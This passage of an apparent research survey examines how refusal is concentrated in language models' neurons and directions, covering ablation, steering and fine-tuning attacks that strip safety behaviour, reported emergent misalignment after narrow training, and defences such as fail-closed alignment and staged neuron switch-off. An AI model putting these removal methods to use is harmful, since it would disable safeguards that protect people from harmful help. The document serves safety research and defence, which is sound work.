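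Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, found far fewer neurons. They studied ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters that accept images and text, including some trained to reason before answering. They counted a neuron only if it affected refusal significantly more than a control group of 300 other neurons did. This left 48 to 130 neurons per model, about 0.01% of the total. Removing them reduced refusal of direct harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, changed by less than 2% in seven of the models and by at most 7.4% in the other three.

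The drop in refusal varied widely around the average, from 87 points in one model to only 8 in another, which still refused 90% of the requests. The number of safety neurons didn't grow with model size, so Li and colleagues suspect that the number depends more on the method of safety training. They also found that some models mostly lost stock phrases such as "I cannot" rather than the decision to refuse.

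The figures of about 100 neurons and 20,000 neurons are compatible because they measure different things. Reproducing nearly all of the safety improvement took 20,000 neurons, while about 100 had a clearly detectable effect of their own, and in several models refusal mostly persisted without them.

Concentration also depends on whether the harmful content arrives as text or as an image. For harmful images paired with a neutral question, the same method found at most nine safety neurons per model, and switching them off had no consistent effect on new images. Li and colleagues conclude that safety behaviour for images is spread across many more dimensions. This spread doesn't make it stronger, since these models can comply with harmful requests in images even when they would refuse the same content as text.

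### Several features without working redundancy

Coalson and Hong argue that even when several directions and dozens of neurons contribute to refusal, the failure of one of them is usually enough to stop the model from refusing.

Suppose a model refuses when the values of three features add up to more than 1, and a harmful request produces values of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The total is 1.3, so the model refuses. Without the first feature, the total is 0.5 and the model complies. A researcher could correctly report that all three features contribute to refusal, but the second and third can't sustain it without the first. For redundancy to preserve refusal, each feature, or at least some group that excludes the first, would have to exceed the threshold by itself.

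Coalson and Hong describe the first arrangement as fail-open, a term from security engineering. An electric lock is fail-open if it opens when the power goes out and fail-closed if it stays shut. Their main evidence comes from four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, which gave harmful answers to between 1% and 2.5% of 200 harmful prompts. With one direction removed, they gave harmful answers to between 60% and 92%. Any other refusal features in these models didn't prevent most of the harmful answers, though they may have prevented some, since two of the models still gave no harmful answer to at least a third of the prompts.

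Another experiment shows why counting features is misleading. Coalson and Hong trained a version of Llama-3-8B to keep refusing while one refusal direction at a time was missing, and ended up with ten directions. Adding any one of five of these made the model noticeably more likely to refuse harmless prompts, so it seemed to have several ways to refuse. But when they removed the directions cumulatively, the attack success rate rose steadily from 0% to 97%. A test of redundancy should therefore measure whether refusal survives when the other features are removed, rather than whether a feature can induce refusal.

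Some backup does exist among neurons. When Li and colleagues switched off the first group of safety neurons they found, others that had not shown up before became important. The first search found only 38% to 78% of the eventual total. This resembles the self-repair seen in other parts of language models, where one component compensates for the loss of another.

These results are compatible if the backup neurons write to the same direction as the neurons they replace. Other neurons would then supply the refusal signal when a few are lost, but losing the direction would block the signal from all of them, so redundancy among neurons would offer little protection. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

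### Exposure with open weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can access these directions and neurons directly. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, designed a defence for this case. They tested two existing attacks that exploit concentrated safety behaviour on four open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. An automatic judge scored the answers from 0 (a refusal or nothing useful) to 1 (specific and convincing harmful help), and the attacks produced average scores of 0.65 to 0.79. Filters on a model's inputs and outputs don't prevent these attacks, because whoever runs the model can leave the filters out.

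Open weights are also exposed because attackers can fine-tune the model, which can weaken refusal without any knowledge of where it is located. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude such attackers from their analysis. When refusal is concentrated, an attacker can weaken it without a long training run, and the model keeps nearly all of its general ability.

Fine-tuning services and hosted steering interfaces expose less, because the host limits what users can change. Coalson and Hong's results allow a rough comparison for people who can only write prompts. Four of the six kinds of jailbreak they tested need no access to the model's internals, and the other two use that access to write the prompt. The table gives the attack success rate for the most effective jailbreak of each type.

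| Model | No attack | Prompt written without internal access | Prompt written with internal access | One direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1% | 11% | 58% | 66.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.5% | 23% | 17.5% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2% | 39% | 89.5% | 91% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.5% | 82% | 81% | 60% |

In the two Llama models, removing one direction weakened refusal far more than any prompt did, but in Gemma-2-9B the best prompts weakened it more than removing the direction. The effect of an internal intervention therefore does not reliably predict how vulnerable a model is to prompts, and can overestimate or underestimate it.

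All of these measurements come from open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most come from models with fewer than 15 billion. Coalson and Hong did not test models trained to reason before answering, and they note that such training might produce a different refusal mechanism. Only the companies that run the leading closed models can check how concentrated refusal is in those models.

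### What prompts can and cannot reproduce

The proof by Mishra and colleagues that prompts almost surely can't reproduce a steered state exactly is a theoretical reason to keep the two kinds of weakness apart. It runs as follows:

1. Take a steered prompt and any other prompt without steering, and let g be the squared distance between the activations that they produce. A perfect match means that g = 0.
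2. If the model uses smooth response curves, g is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that near any point it equals a power series.
3. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, x² − y is zero on a curve, and a curve has no area.
4. For at least some weights, g is not zero, so it isn't zero everywhere. A model with random starting weights therefore has zero probability of producing a match.
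5. Ordinary training for a finite number of steps doesn't change this, by an extension of earlier work on how prompts map to activations.
6. The possible prompts can be listed one by one, and adding up a list of zero probabilities still gives zero.

The proof assumes exact numbers, but computers round them, which can make two different states identical. When Mishra and colleagues checked a heavily rounded model, they still found no match. They also tried to work backwards from steered activations to a prompt in three models with up to about 1 billion parameters, and every attempt failed at the first token. When they used the nearest available tokens instead, they usually recovered the original prompt, and the model responded to it as if nobody had steered it.

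A hardened version of Llama-3-8B resisted a simple prompt attack but remained vulnerable to steering. Mishra and colleagues report that the prompt attack succeeded 93% of the time on the original model and never on the hardened one, while steering succeeded 91% of the time on the hardened one. They detected success by matching phrases, which may overstate these rates. Coalson and Hong tested a model hardened by the same method, using a classifier that judges harmfulness. Prompt attacks succeeded 2% of the time on average, compared with 52% after one direction was removed.

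The jailbreaks that Coalson and Hong measured reduced activity along the refusal direction by up to 83% compared with the same harmful requests in plain form. This could have been a side effect, so they tested whether it mattered for one attack, which succeeded 82% of the time against a version of Gemma-2-9B and reduced the activity by 96%. When they restored the direction while the model was answering, the success rate fell to 0%. Adding a random vector of the same length instead left it at 80%. The attack evidently worked by suppressing the refusal direction, although this result covers only one attack on one model.

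The two findings are consistent because an attacker needs the behaviour, not the exact state. Suppose that an activation has two coordinates, and that the model refuses whenever the first is above 2:

| Situation | Activation | Model refuses? | Distance from the steered state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (5, 0) | Yes | 5 |
| Same request, steered | (0, 0) | No | 0 |
| Adversarial prompt | (1, 12) | No | About 12 |

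The adversarial prompt reduces the first coordinate by 80%, which is enough to stop the refusal. This happens even though the prompt leaves the model further from the steered state than the plain request does.

Mishra and colleagues observed something similar. As they made adversarial prompts longer, the prompts became better at preventing refusal, but the model's activations moved further from the steered ones. They take this as a sign that prompts and steering work by different mechanisms. That may be partly true, but overall distance isn't enough to establish it, because a long prompt also changes an activation in many ways unrelated to refusal, as with the second coordinate here.

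The proof also leaves open whether prompts can bring a model close to a steered state. Like prompts, fractions can be listed one by one, yet there are fractions arbitrarily close to any number. Prompts have a maximum length, so they can't come arbitrarily close to every state, but they may come close enough. Mishra and colleagues leave how close they can come to future work. Until this is known, a steering result can suggest which prompt attacks to look for, but only tests with prompts can show whether a closed model is vulnerable to them.

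### Whether attacking is easier than steering

People often argue that internal control points favour attackers because breaking a behaviour takes less precision than controlling it. Zhang's certificate illustrates this difference. A developer adjusting refusal must bring it close to a chosen level on every prompt while leaving everything else nearly unchanged. An attacker only has to push refusal below some threshold on harmful prompts, and can overshoot as long as the answers remain useful.

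Experiments by Joad and colleagues support the first half of this claim. They built a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts on which each unsteered model wrongly answered half of the harmful prompts and wrongly refused half of the harmless ones. They then steered each model towards refusal with each of the 11 directions in turn. The table shows the lowest and highest results across directions.

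| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model, unsteered | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92–100% | 93–100% | 49–52% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65–100% | 70–100% | 48–52% |
| Qwen-7B | 50–97% | 47–100% | 48–54% |

Strong steering stopped nearly all harmful answers but also nearly all helpful ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. At lower doses the rates of harmful and helpful answers rose together, so weaker steering would not have solved the problem. Steering with features from sparse autoencoders gave much the same trade-off, with at best 56% correct. The direction controls how readily the model refuses but doesn't help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

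Steering can also weaken refusal by accident, as it did with the vectors that Li and Kasneci corrected. But attackers still need to choose which neurons to switch off, since switching off random ones barely affected safety in tests by Shi and colleagues.

However, the argument does not hold in general. Wang and colleagues could not reliably remove general refusal, even with five directions. How easy a behaviour is to break also depends on how concentrated it is. An attacker may also need precision. To make a tampered model pass safety tests but misbehave on one topic, the attacker has to leave everything else unchanged, which is the same problem a developer faces.

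Developers also sometimes need only a crude change. Making a model refuse everything is as easy as making it refuse nothing, and could be useful as an emergency stop. Crude changes are easier than selective ones, which favours attackers only because crude changes usually suit them better.

Keeping the weights private can shift the advantage to the developer, who can read and write the activations directly, while the attacker can only influence them through text. The developer can then use a separate check to decide when to intervene, as in the conditional steering that Siu and colleagues tested. If the weights are open, the attacker can delete this check.

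## What fine-tuning does to control points

Unlike steering, fine-tuning can change every weight, and it adjusts them until the model's outputs fit the new training data. If some weights are frozen, training can often reach the same result by changing others, so a control point that looks decisive in steering experiments may offer little protection against further training.

Suppose that a model refuses harmful requests when two weights add up to more than 0.5. Safety training has set the first weight to 1 and left the second at 0. New training then pushes the total towards 0. Both weights have the same effect on the total, so gradient-based training changes them equally unless someone freezes one:

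| | First weight | Second weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After training both weights | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| After training with the first weight frozen | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The model stops refusing either way. In the last row, someone who inspected only the first weight would conclude that the safeguard was intact. Even freezing a real neuron's weights doesn't keep its output constant, because earlier layers can still change its input.

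### Where ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusal

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the training data are harmless. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the refusal direction drifts during ordinary instruction tuning and identifies this drift as a main cause of the decline in safety. Constraining the drift reduced that decline.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, represent refusal at each layer by k perpendicular directions instead of one. They find these directions again after training and compare the two sets:

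drift = 1 − (c₁ + … + cₖ)/k

Each c is the cosine of an angle between the old set of directions and the new one. With a single direction, a cosine of 0.8 gives a drift of 0.2. As a stress test, they fine-tuned models on ten harmful examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, the drift grew throughout training, harmful prompts produced less and less activity along the original directions, and the attack success rate rose. By the end, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B complied with 68% to 75% of the requests in three sets of harmful prompts.

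These measurements show that the directions move, but not which weights are responsible. To investigate this, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, compared Llama-2-7B-chat with a version further trained on medical text. On harmful prompts, the layer they studied added roughly a quarter less along the refusal direction in the medical version. In this model, at least, almost none of the drop came from that layer's own weights. Earlier layers were passing a weaker signal to the control point.

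Simple tests can miss this kind of weakness. The medical model still refused all 100 plain harmful requests, but an automated attack that optimises the prompt text succeeded 31% of the time.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes the idea that safety has its own directions. It looked for separate safety subspaces in both weights and activations, and argues that safety overlaps with the parts of the model that support general learning. If so, a developer can't protect a few directions from fine-tuning without also restricting what the model can learn.

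### Freezing the sites that carry safety

If a small share of a model's weights carries its safety behaviour, freezing those weights might preserve that behaviour during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They fine-tuned the model on 10, 50 or 100 examples from a general instruction dataset while freezing increasing shares of its weights, starting with those most important for safety. The table gives the attack success rate after training.

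| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

The same study had found that safety depended on only about 3% of the weights. Freezing three times that share during fine-tuning made no difference, and freezing two thirds did little once there were 50 fine-tuning examples. Wei and colleagues point to the hypothesis that fine-tuning creates alternative pathways around the existing safety mechanism, as in the example with two weights. Their results fit this hypothesis, but they didn't trace any such pathway.

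More recent results are better. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that protecting safety-critical weights kept the loss of safety within 1% over 1,000 iterations of instruction tuning on several tasks. A better choice of weights may explain part of the difference. The training data may also contribute, since training on a task that does little to discourage refusal would not push the other weights to bypass the protected ones.

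Asif and Amiri restrict what training does to activations instead of freezing neurons. They leave all the original weights unchanged and train small modules that edit activations at chosen layers. The quantity that training minimises is

task loss + λ × (squared length of the part of each edit that lies along the refusal directions)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the first coordinate is the refusal direction, an edit of (3, 4) incurs a penalty of 9, while an edit of (0, 4) incurs none. The table shows how far this protected the two models from the ten harmful examples, compared with LoRA, a common kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, and with two earlier defences.

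| Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| LoRA | 68–75% |
| Circuit Breaker | 22–30% |
| RepBend | 11–18% |
| RefusalGuard | 1–3% |

This approach probably works better than freezing neurons because training can change only the modules, and the penalty applies to all of them. When only a few neurons are frozen, training can still change the others to write along the refusal direction. But some of the protection may come from limiting how much the model learns, since accuracy on mathematics and two other tests was 6 to 10 percentage points lower than with LoRA.

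A 2026 method called SafeNeuron freezes safety neurons during safety training, so that the model has to learn to refuse through other neurons as well.

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can freeze weights or add a penalty without the customer's agreement, but someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune them without either measure.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the training data. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give hostile or harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, which they called emergent misalignment. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions.

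Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues then produced the same effect in open-weight models, some with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, by training them on narrow sets of bad advice. In Qwen2.5-14B, a tiny add-on that could write to the model along only nine directions was enough. Six of the nine contributed to misalignment in general, and two were specific to the subject of the training data. The researchers computed a misalignment direction from the activations of one fine-tuned model. Removing this direction suppressed most of the misaligned answers, even in models trained on different data with larger add-ons.

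OpenAI found something similar in GPT-4o, using sparse autoencoders to identify a few features that became more active in the misaligned models. The most important one normally responds to text in the voice of morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour.

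Two groups thus found a shared control point with different methods and different models, and both showed that it had a causal effect. Using this shared direction seems to be the easiest way for a model to fit bad training data, but not the only way. Soligo, Turner and colleagues later trained a model to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere, by penalising changes in its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, training tended to produce general misalignment, which fitted the data more efficiently.

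### Steering during training

In 2025 work on persona vectors, Anthropic researchers used directions of this kind to prevent unwanted traits. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on many datasets, some of which encouraged malice, sycophancy or hallucination. The further a model's activations moved along a trait's direction during fine-tuning, the more of that trait the model tended to show afterwards (correlations of 0.76 to 0.97).

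They then added the direction for the unwanted trait during training and removed it afterwards. A small example shows why this can work. Suppose a model starts with a sycophancy score of 0 but would fit the training data best with a score of 3. Ordinary training changes the weights until the score is 3. If steering raises the score to 3 during training, the weights don't need to change, and the score returns to 0 when the steering stops.

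In Anthropic's tests, models steered during training picked up less of the unwanted trait. They also kept more of their general knowledge than models trained normally and then steered against the trait. Freezing weights leaves the pressure from the training data in place, so training changes other weights instead. Steering during training reduces that pressure, but it works only for traits that someone has anticipated and found a direction for. Any part of the trait that the direction doesn't capture can still end up in the weights.

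### Training only the safety neurons

Several groups have tried to improve safety by training only the neurons or weights where it seems to be concentrated. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* to reduce the harm score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 65.5 to 2.0. They also developed a variant that separates safety neurons from those needed for general abilities, so that later fine-tuning disturbs them less. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* reports that training 1% of the weights for 100 iterations more than halved attack success rates on models without safety training.

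To test whether the choice of neurons matters, researchers need to train an equal number of random neurons for comparison, because a low harm score alone shows only that sparse training works. When Shi and colleagues did this, updating less than 0.03% of a vision-language model's parameters, training the safety neurons consistently gave better results than training random neurons from the same layers, so the choice does matter. But training the random neurons also prevented most of the attacks that had previously succeeded. Training can evidently put a behaviour in neurons other than those where it currently resides. This flexibility helps developers add safety by training few parameters, but it also lets fine-tuning change a behaviour even when the neurons that currently control it are frozen.

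Ordinary safety training also changes more than the sites that look most relevant. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. In the four models they tested, most of the reduction in toxicity came from small shifts spread across all the feed-forward neurons. Suppressing the few neurons that promote toxic words, which earlier explanations had proposed as the mechanism, accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the effect.

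The choice of neurons may matter more for repairs. In *NLSR*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues look for safety neurons that harmful fine-tuning has damaged and restore them without further training. This suits fine-tuning services, where the host still has the original model for comparison.

### Carrying safety from English to other languages

Models are often less safe in languages with little safety training data. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) found that this is partly because different neurons respond in different languages. They amplified the safety neurons for English while models answered harmful prompts in other languages, which made the answers safer, but by varying amounts. Widely used languages shared more of their safety neurons with English than less common ones did. Where the overlap is small, amplification mostly strengthens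 the wrong pattern of neuron activity.

They therefore edit the weights that feed the safety neurons. The edit ΔW minimises

‖X_low ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_safe ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

X_low contains the inputs that harmful prompts in the weaker language produce at the edited layer, and X_safe contains those from harmless prompts. D is the gap between the neurons' current values and the values that harmful prompts in English produce. The first term closes this gap, the second limits the edit's effect on harmless prompts, and the third keeps the edit small. γ and λ set the balance among the three terms.

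A safety neuron with two inputs might have weights of (1, 0). A harmful prompt in the weaker language gives inputs of (1, 2), so the neuron's value is 1, while the English version gives 5, a gap of 4. Harmless prompts give inputs of (1, 0). Raising the first weight by 4 would close the gap but would also add 4 on harmless prompts. Raising the second weight by 2 would close the gap and add nothing on harmless prompts, so the formula gives a change close to (0, 2).

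Liang and colleagues also limit the edit to a few independent patterns, because they have only a small number of example prompts and a less restricted edit could overfit to them. They then compute the best edit directly from an exact formula, with no training. In tests on Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models across eight languages, the edit substantially reduced attack success in the weaker languages, with a negligible effect on general reasoning.

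### Turning steering vectors into weight edits

Steering requires extra code whenever the model runs, but a weight edit can have much the same effect without it. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) offers a theoretical reason for this. It describes a prompt's influence as a set of temporary weight changes, one for each token, which can be combined into a single lasting edit.

*Steer2Edit* (2026) converts a steering vector into a small edit for each component. The edited component's output changes by

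λ(k·x)u

where x is the component's input, u points along the steered behaviour, k determines which inputs trigger the change, and λ sets its strength. With λ = 0.5, an input for which k·x is 2 adds exactly u, and an input for which k·x is 0 adds nothing. *WAQS* (2026) allows the push to depend on the input in a more flexible way. It takes the push from the slope of a quadratic function of the activation. The slope of x² is 2x, a straight line, and weights can carry out any calculation of that form, so this push also needs no extra code.

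Chhabra and colleagues use a weight edit to repair refusal after fine-tuning. Their method, SPECTRA, takes the refusal direction r from the original model and edits the fine-tuned one so that a block's output h becomes

h + βr, where β = α(r·Πh)

Π keeps only the part of h that lies in the directions most active on harmful prompts, and α sets the strength of the edit. If r·Πh is 2 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, an α of 0.5 adds r on the harmful prompts and nothing on the harmless ones. Because the edit only scales a refusal signal that is already there, fine-tuning must have weakened that signal without erasing it wherever the edit works.

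The edit worked much better in some models than in others. The table shows the attack success rate before and after the edit for two models fine-tuned on financial text.

| Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, automated attack | 66% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, harmful financial requests | 72% | 7% |
| Llama-2-7B, automated attack | 62% | 47% |
| Llama-2-7B, harmful financial requests | 8% | 7% |

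SPECTRA raised refusals of harmless instructions by an average of 0.2 percentage points across five fine-tuned models, compared with 20 points for *Steer2Edit* and 62 for conditional steering. The 62-point increase is surprising because Siu and colleagues found that conditional steering had few side effects. Each method's results depend heavily on how strongly it is applied, and false refusals alone don't show which method has the best trade-off.

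### Whether a control point survives retraining

The repair experiments also tested whether an old refusal direction is still useful in a retrained model. In the medical version of Llama-2, fine-tuning had shifted the layer at which the standard search found the refusal direction. Chhabra and colleagues tried both the original direction and the newly estimated one, at both the old layer and the new one, using a simpler edit without Π:

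| Direction and layer | Success of the automated attack |
|---|---|
| No edit | 31% |
| Original direction, new layer | 4% |
| Original direction, old layer | 20% |
| New direction, new layer | 25% |
| New direction, old layer | 27% |

The direction remained useful, but the best place to apply it had changed. Re-estimating the direction in the retrained model made it less effective, apparently because the new direction distinguished harmful prompts less sharply at the last token before the answer. These results cover only one model and one attack, and the best combination increased the success rate of a different attack from 1.4% to 2.8%.

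Steering along a direction can still work even if the behaviour no longer depends on that direction. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) built two steering effects, one that suppressed refusal and one that shortened answers, into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They then gave the edited models ordinary further training, either on example answers or with a reward model that scored the models' own answers. The table shows the averages.

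| Stage | Harmful requests refused | Length of brief answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 90% | 108 tokens |
| After the edit | 6% | 61 tokens |
| After training on example answers | 61% | 69 tokens |
| After training with a reward model | 7% | 59 tokens |

Only about 0.1% of the example answers were refusals, but this was enough to bring back most of the lost refusal, with results ranging from 45% in Llama-3-8B to 86% in Qwen3-14B. In the other kind of training, the reward model penalised harmful answers, but this signal was sparser and refusal hardly recovered. The two kinds of training used different data, so the comparison doesn't show that one method generally preserves edits better than the other. Glass and colleagues conclude that an edit lasts until the training data push against it. The results for answer length mostly fit this, since the data contained little that favoured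 longer answers, but one model still returned to its original length.

Training barely reversed the edits, restoring on average only 0.4% of the original strength along the steered direction, and never more than 2%, even where refusal had fully returned. It changed the weights more along that direction than along random ones, but the pattern of these changes was almost unrelated to the one the edit had removed. The models must have recovered refusal in some other way, perhaps through existing circuits.

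Glass and colleagues suspect that the recovered refusal no longer depends on the original direction, so removing that direction again would have little effect. They didn't test this. If they are right, retraining a model can make both an attacker's knowledge of a weak point and a developer's knowledge of a useful control out of date. Inspecting the weights wouldn't reveal the change, because the edit was still almost entirely in place in all 20 of their training runs.

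## Spreading safety behaviour across redundant pathways

Retraining apparently gave the models edited by Glass and colleagues a second route to refusal. A developer could deliberately build such a spare route into a model before anyone attacks it. Engineers face a similar problem when they plan for actuator failure, and control theory has a precise formulation of it.

### Backup actuators

In *Actuator Placement for Structural Controllability beyond Strong Connectivity and towards Robustness*, Guo, Karaca and colleagues (2021) look for the smallest set of backup actuators for a network that already has working actuators. If any one actuator fails, switching on one backup must make the network structurally controllable again. A backup may sit at the same node as the actuator it replaces.

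In a star network, a hub (node 1) drives three leaves (nodes 2, 3 and 4). The hub can pass independent control to only one leaf, so the network needs three actuators. If these are at nodes 1, 2 and 3, the hub controls node 4.

| Failed actuator | Where a backup would restore control |
|---|---|
| Node 1 | Node 1 |
| Node 2 | Node 2 or 4 |
| Node 3 | Node 3 or 4 |

The backup for the hub's actuator has to be at the hub itself (node 1), because no link leads to it. If the actuator at node 2 fails, nodes 2 and 4 both depend on the hub, so one of them needs its own input. Backups at nodes 1 and 4 are enough to cover all three actuators.

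Guo and colleagues prove that choosing the fewest backups is equivalent to the hitting set problem, which is to find the smallest collection that includes at least one member of each of several given groups. In the star, the groups are the three entries in the right-hand column. An algorithm can find these groups quickly from the network's maximum matching, but the hitting set problem is NP-hard, so designers must use approximations for large networks.

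Having more actuators than necessary doesn't guarantee a backup. Guo and colleagues placed nine actuators in a test network to keep the control energy low, although three would have been enough for structural controllability. Losing the one at node 1 or the one at node 2 still made the network uncontrollable. A backup for node 1 could go at node 1 or 3, but a backup for node 2 had to go at node 2, so they chose nodes 2 and 3 for the backups. Refusal can fail in the same way if a model has several refusal features but the others can't sustain refusal without the main one.

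The method also assumes that only one actuator fails at a time. If the actuators at nodes 2 and 3 of the star fail together, the backup at node 4 can't replace both. Assuming single failures is reasonable for rare, accidental faults that engineers can repair quickly, but much less so for attacks, because an attacker can disable several components at once and choose the most damaging combination.

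### Training a model to refuse without its earlier pathways

Nobody can attach a backup to a language model's refusal mechanism as an engineer attaches an actuator to a node. The model has to learn the backup. Coalson and Hong use the following loop for what they call fail-closed alignment:

1. Identify a direction that the current model needs in order to refuse, and add it to a list.
2. Remove every direction on the list from the model's activations while it processes harmful prompts.
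3. Train the model to refuse those prompts anyway.
4. Repeat these steps, ten times in the main experiments.

The finished model runs with nothing removed. During training, the quantity to minimise is

−log P(refusal of a harmful prompt, with the listed directions removed) + λ × (KL divergence from the original model on harmless prompts)

The first term creates the new pathway. Used alone, it would reward a model for refusing everything, so the second term keeps answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones. When Coalson and Hong set λ to 0 for Gemma-2-2B, the model answered only 41% of harmless prompts. Raising λ increased this to 94.5% but also raised the attack success rate from 0.1% to 1.8%. They used a λ of 1 in the main experiments.

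It matters that step 2 removes every direction found so far. Take again the model that refuses when three features add up to more than 1, with values of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 on a harmful prompt. Suppose that each round of training raises one feature just enough to bring the total to 1.1. With the first feature removed, training raises the second to 0.9. The next round depends on what else is missing:

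| Removed in the second round | First feature | Second feature | Third feature | Total without the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the second feature | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The first and second features | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the first feature is restored in the second round, the third barely has to change, and the model still complies when the first two are both missing. Removing both forces the third to become sufficient by itself. The loop still doesn't prepare the model for every combination. In the second row, for example, removing the first and third features leaves 0.9, and the model complies.

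The experiments with Llama-3-8B show the same contrast. With all ten directions removed, attacks succeeded 1% of the time against the version trained with all earlier directions removed, compared with 97% against the version trained with one removed at a time. This test is weaker than it looks, because the training itself teaches the model to refuse with the listed directions missing.

Measurements on jailbreaks provide more independent evidence. Five of the ten directions were clearly active when the finished model read harmful prompts. Each of six jailbreaks weakened these five by between 10% and 58%, but none suppressed all five. The other five directions were hardly active. Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds of training produced mechanisms that don't correspond to a single direction, so the model has several working pathways but not necessarily ten.

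They tested the method on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The next table shows results averaged over the five models, including those for two of the earlier defences they used for comparison. Deep Refusal removes the refusal direction at random layers and tokens during training. Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's activations to provoke harmful answers and trains it to resist.

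| Training | Success of six prompt attacks | Ordinary prompts answered | Harmless prompts that look harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 28.4% | 98.4% | 92.4% |
| Deep Refusal | 3.3% | 94.2% | 59.6% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 94.0% | 61.2% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6% | 97.5% | 79.6% |

The difference in attack success between the last two rows is not statistically significant (p = 0.051), so fail-closed alignment's main advantage is fewer false refusals. Its overall compliance rate on harmless prompts, 88.5%, is the average of the last two columns. This average does not show the sizeable drops for some models. Llama-2-7B, for example, answered only 46% of the harmless prompts that look harmful, down from 72%. The 50 test prompts of this kind came from the same collection as 200 of the training prompts, so the model may do worse on less familiar ones.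 Scores on general ability fell by only about half a point.

### Switching off safety neurons in stages

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko apply a similar idea to neurons in a method called Addition by Subtraction. Unlike SafeNeuron, it switches safety neurons off during training as well as freezing them. It starts with a ranked list of safety neurons, about 5% of the neurons in the parts of the model it searches, and works as follows:

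1. Freeze the weights of all the listed neurons.
2. Switch off the fifth of the list that matters most for safety.
3. Train the rest of the model with direct preference optimisation to prefer safe answers to harmful ones.
4. After every 200 training steps, switch off the next fifth, until the whole list is off.
5. When training ends, switch all the listed neurons back on.

The finished model has its original safety neurons plus whatever safe behaviour its other neurons learned while those were switched off. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko switch the safety neurons off gradually because switching them all off at once also damages the model's general ability and leaves it little safe behaviour to build on. They start with the most important ones because, if those stayed on, the model would still refuse nearly all harmful requests and have little to learn.

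Experiments on Gemma-2-2B supported both choices. The table shows harm scores, from 0 to 1, after an attacker removes safety neurons from the trained model.

| Training | Harm score |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.71 |
| Preference training with nothing switched off | 0.52 |
| Random neurons switched off in stages | 0.50 |
| All safety neurons off from the start | 0.38 |
| Safety neurons switched off in stages | 0.23 |

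Preference training alone therefore accounted for about 40% of the improvement. Switching off random neurons added almost nothing, which is good evidence that the choice of neurons matters. The scores also depend on the training settings. Doubling the amount of training worsened the score, raising it from 0.23 to 0.32.

The method reduced harm scores in all four models that Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested. The last column of the next table shows the share of harmless but harmful-looking prompts that the model refused.

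| Model | Neurons removed | Refusal direction removed | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 2% → 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 5% → 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 3% → 1% |

The training procedure finds neurons by the same method as the attack in the second column, so the model might have learned to defeat only that method. The results for the refusal direction, which the training did not target, count against this. A second neuron attack that ranks neurons differently also became less effective after training. Its score fell from 0.50 to 0.05 in Gemma-2-2B and from 0.84 to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-4B improved less, with scores of 0.37 and 0.44 after training, so a determined attacker could still get substantial harmful help from them.

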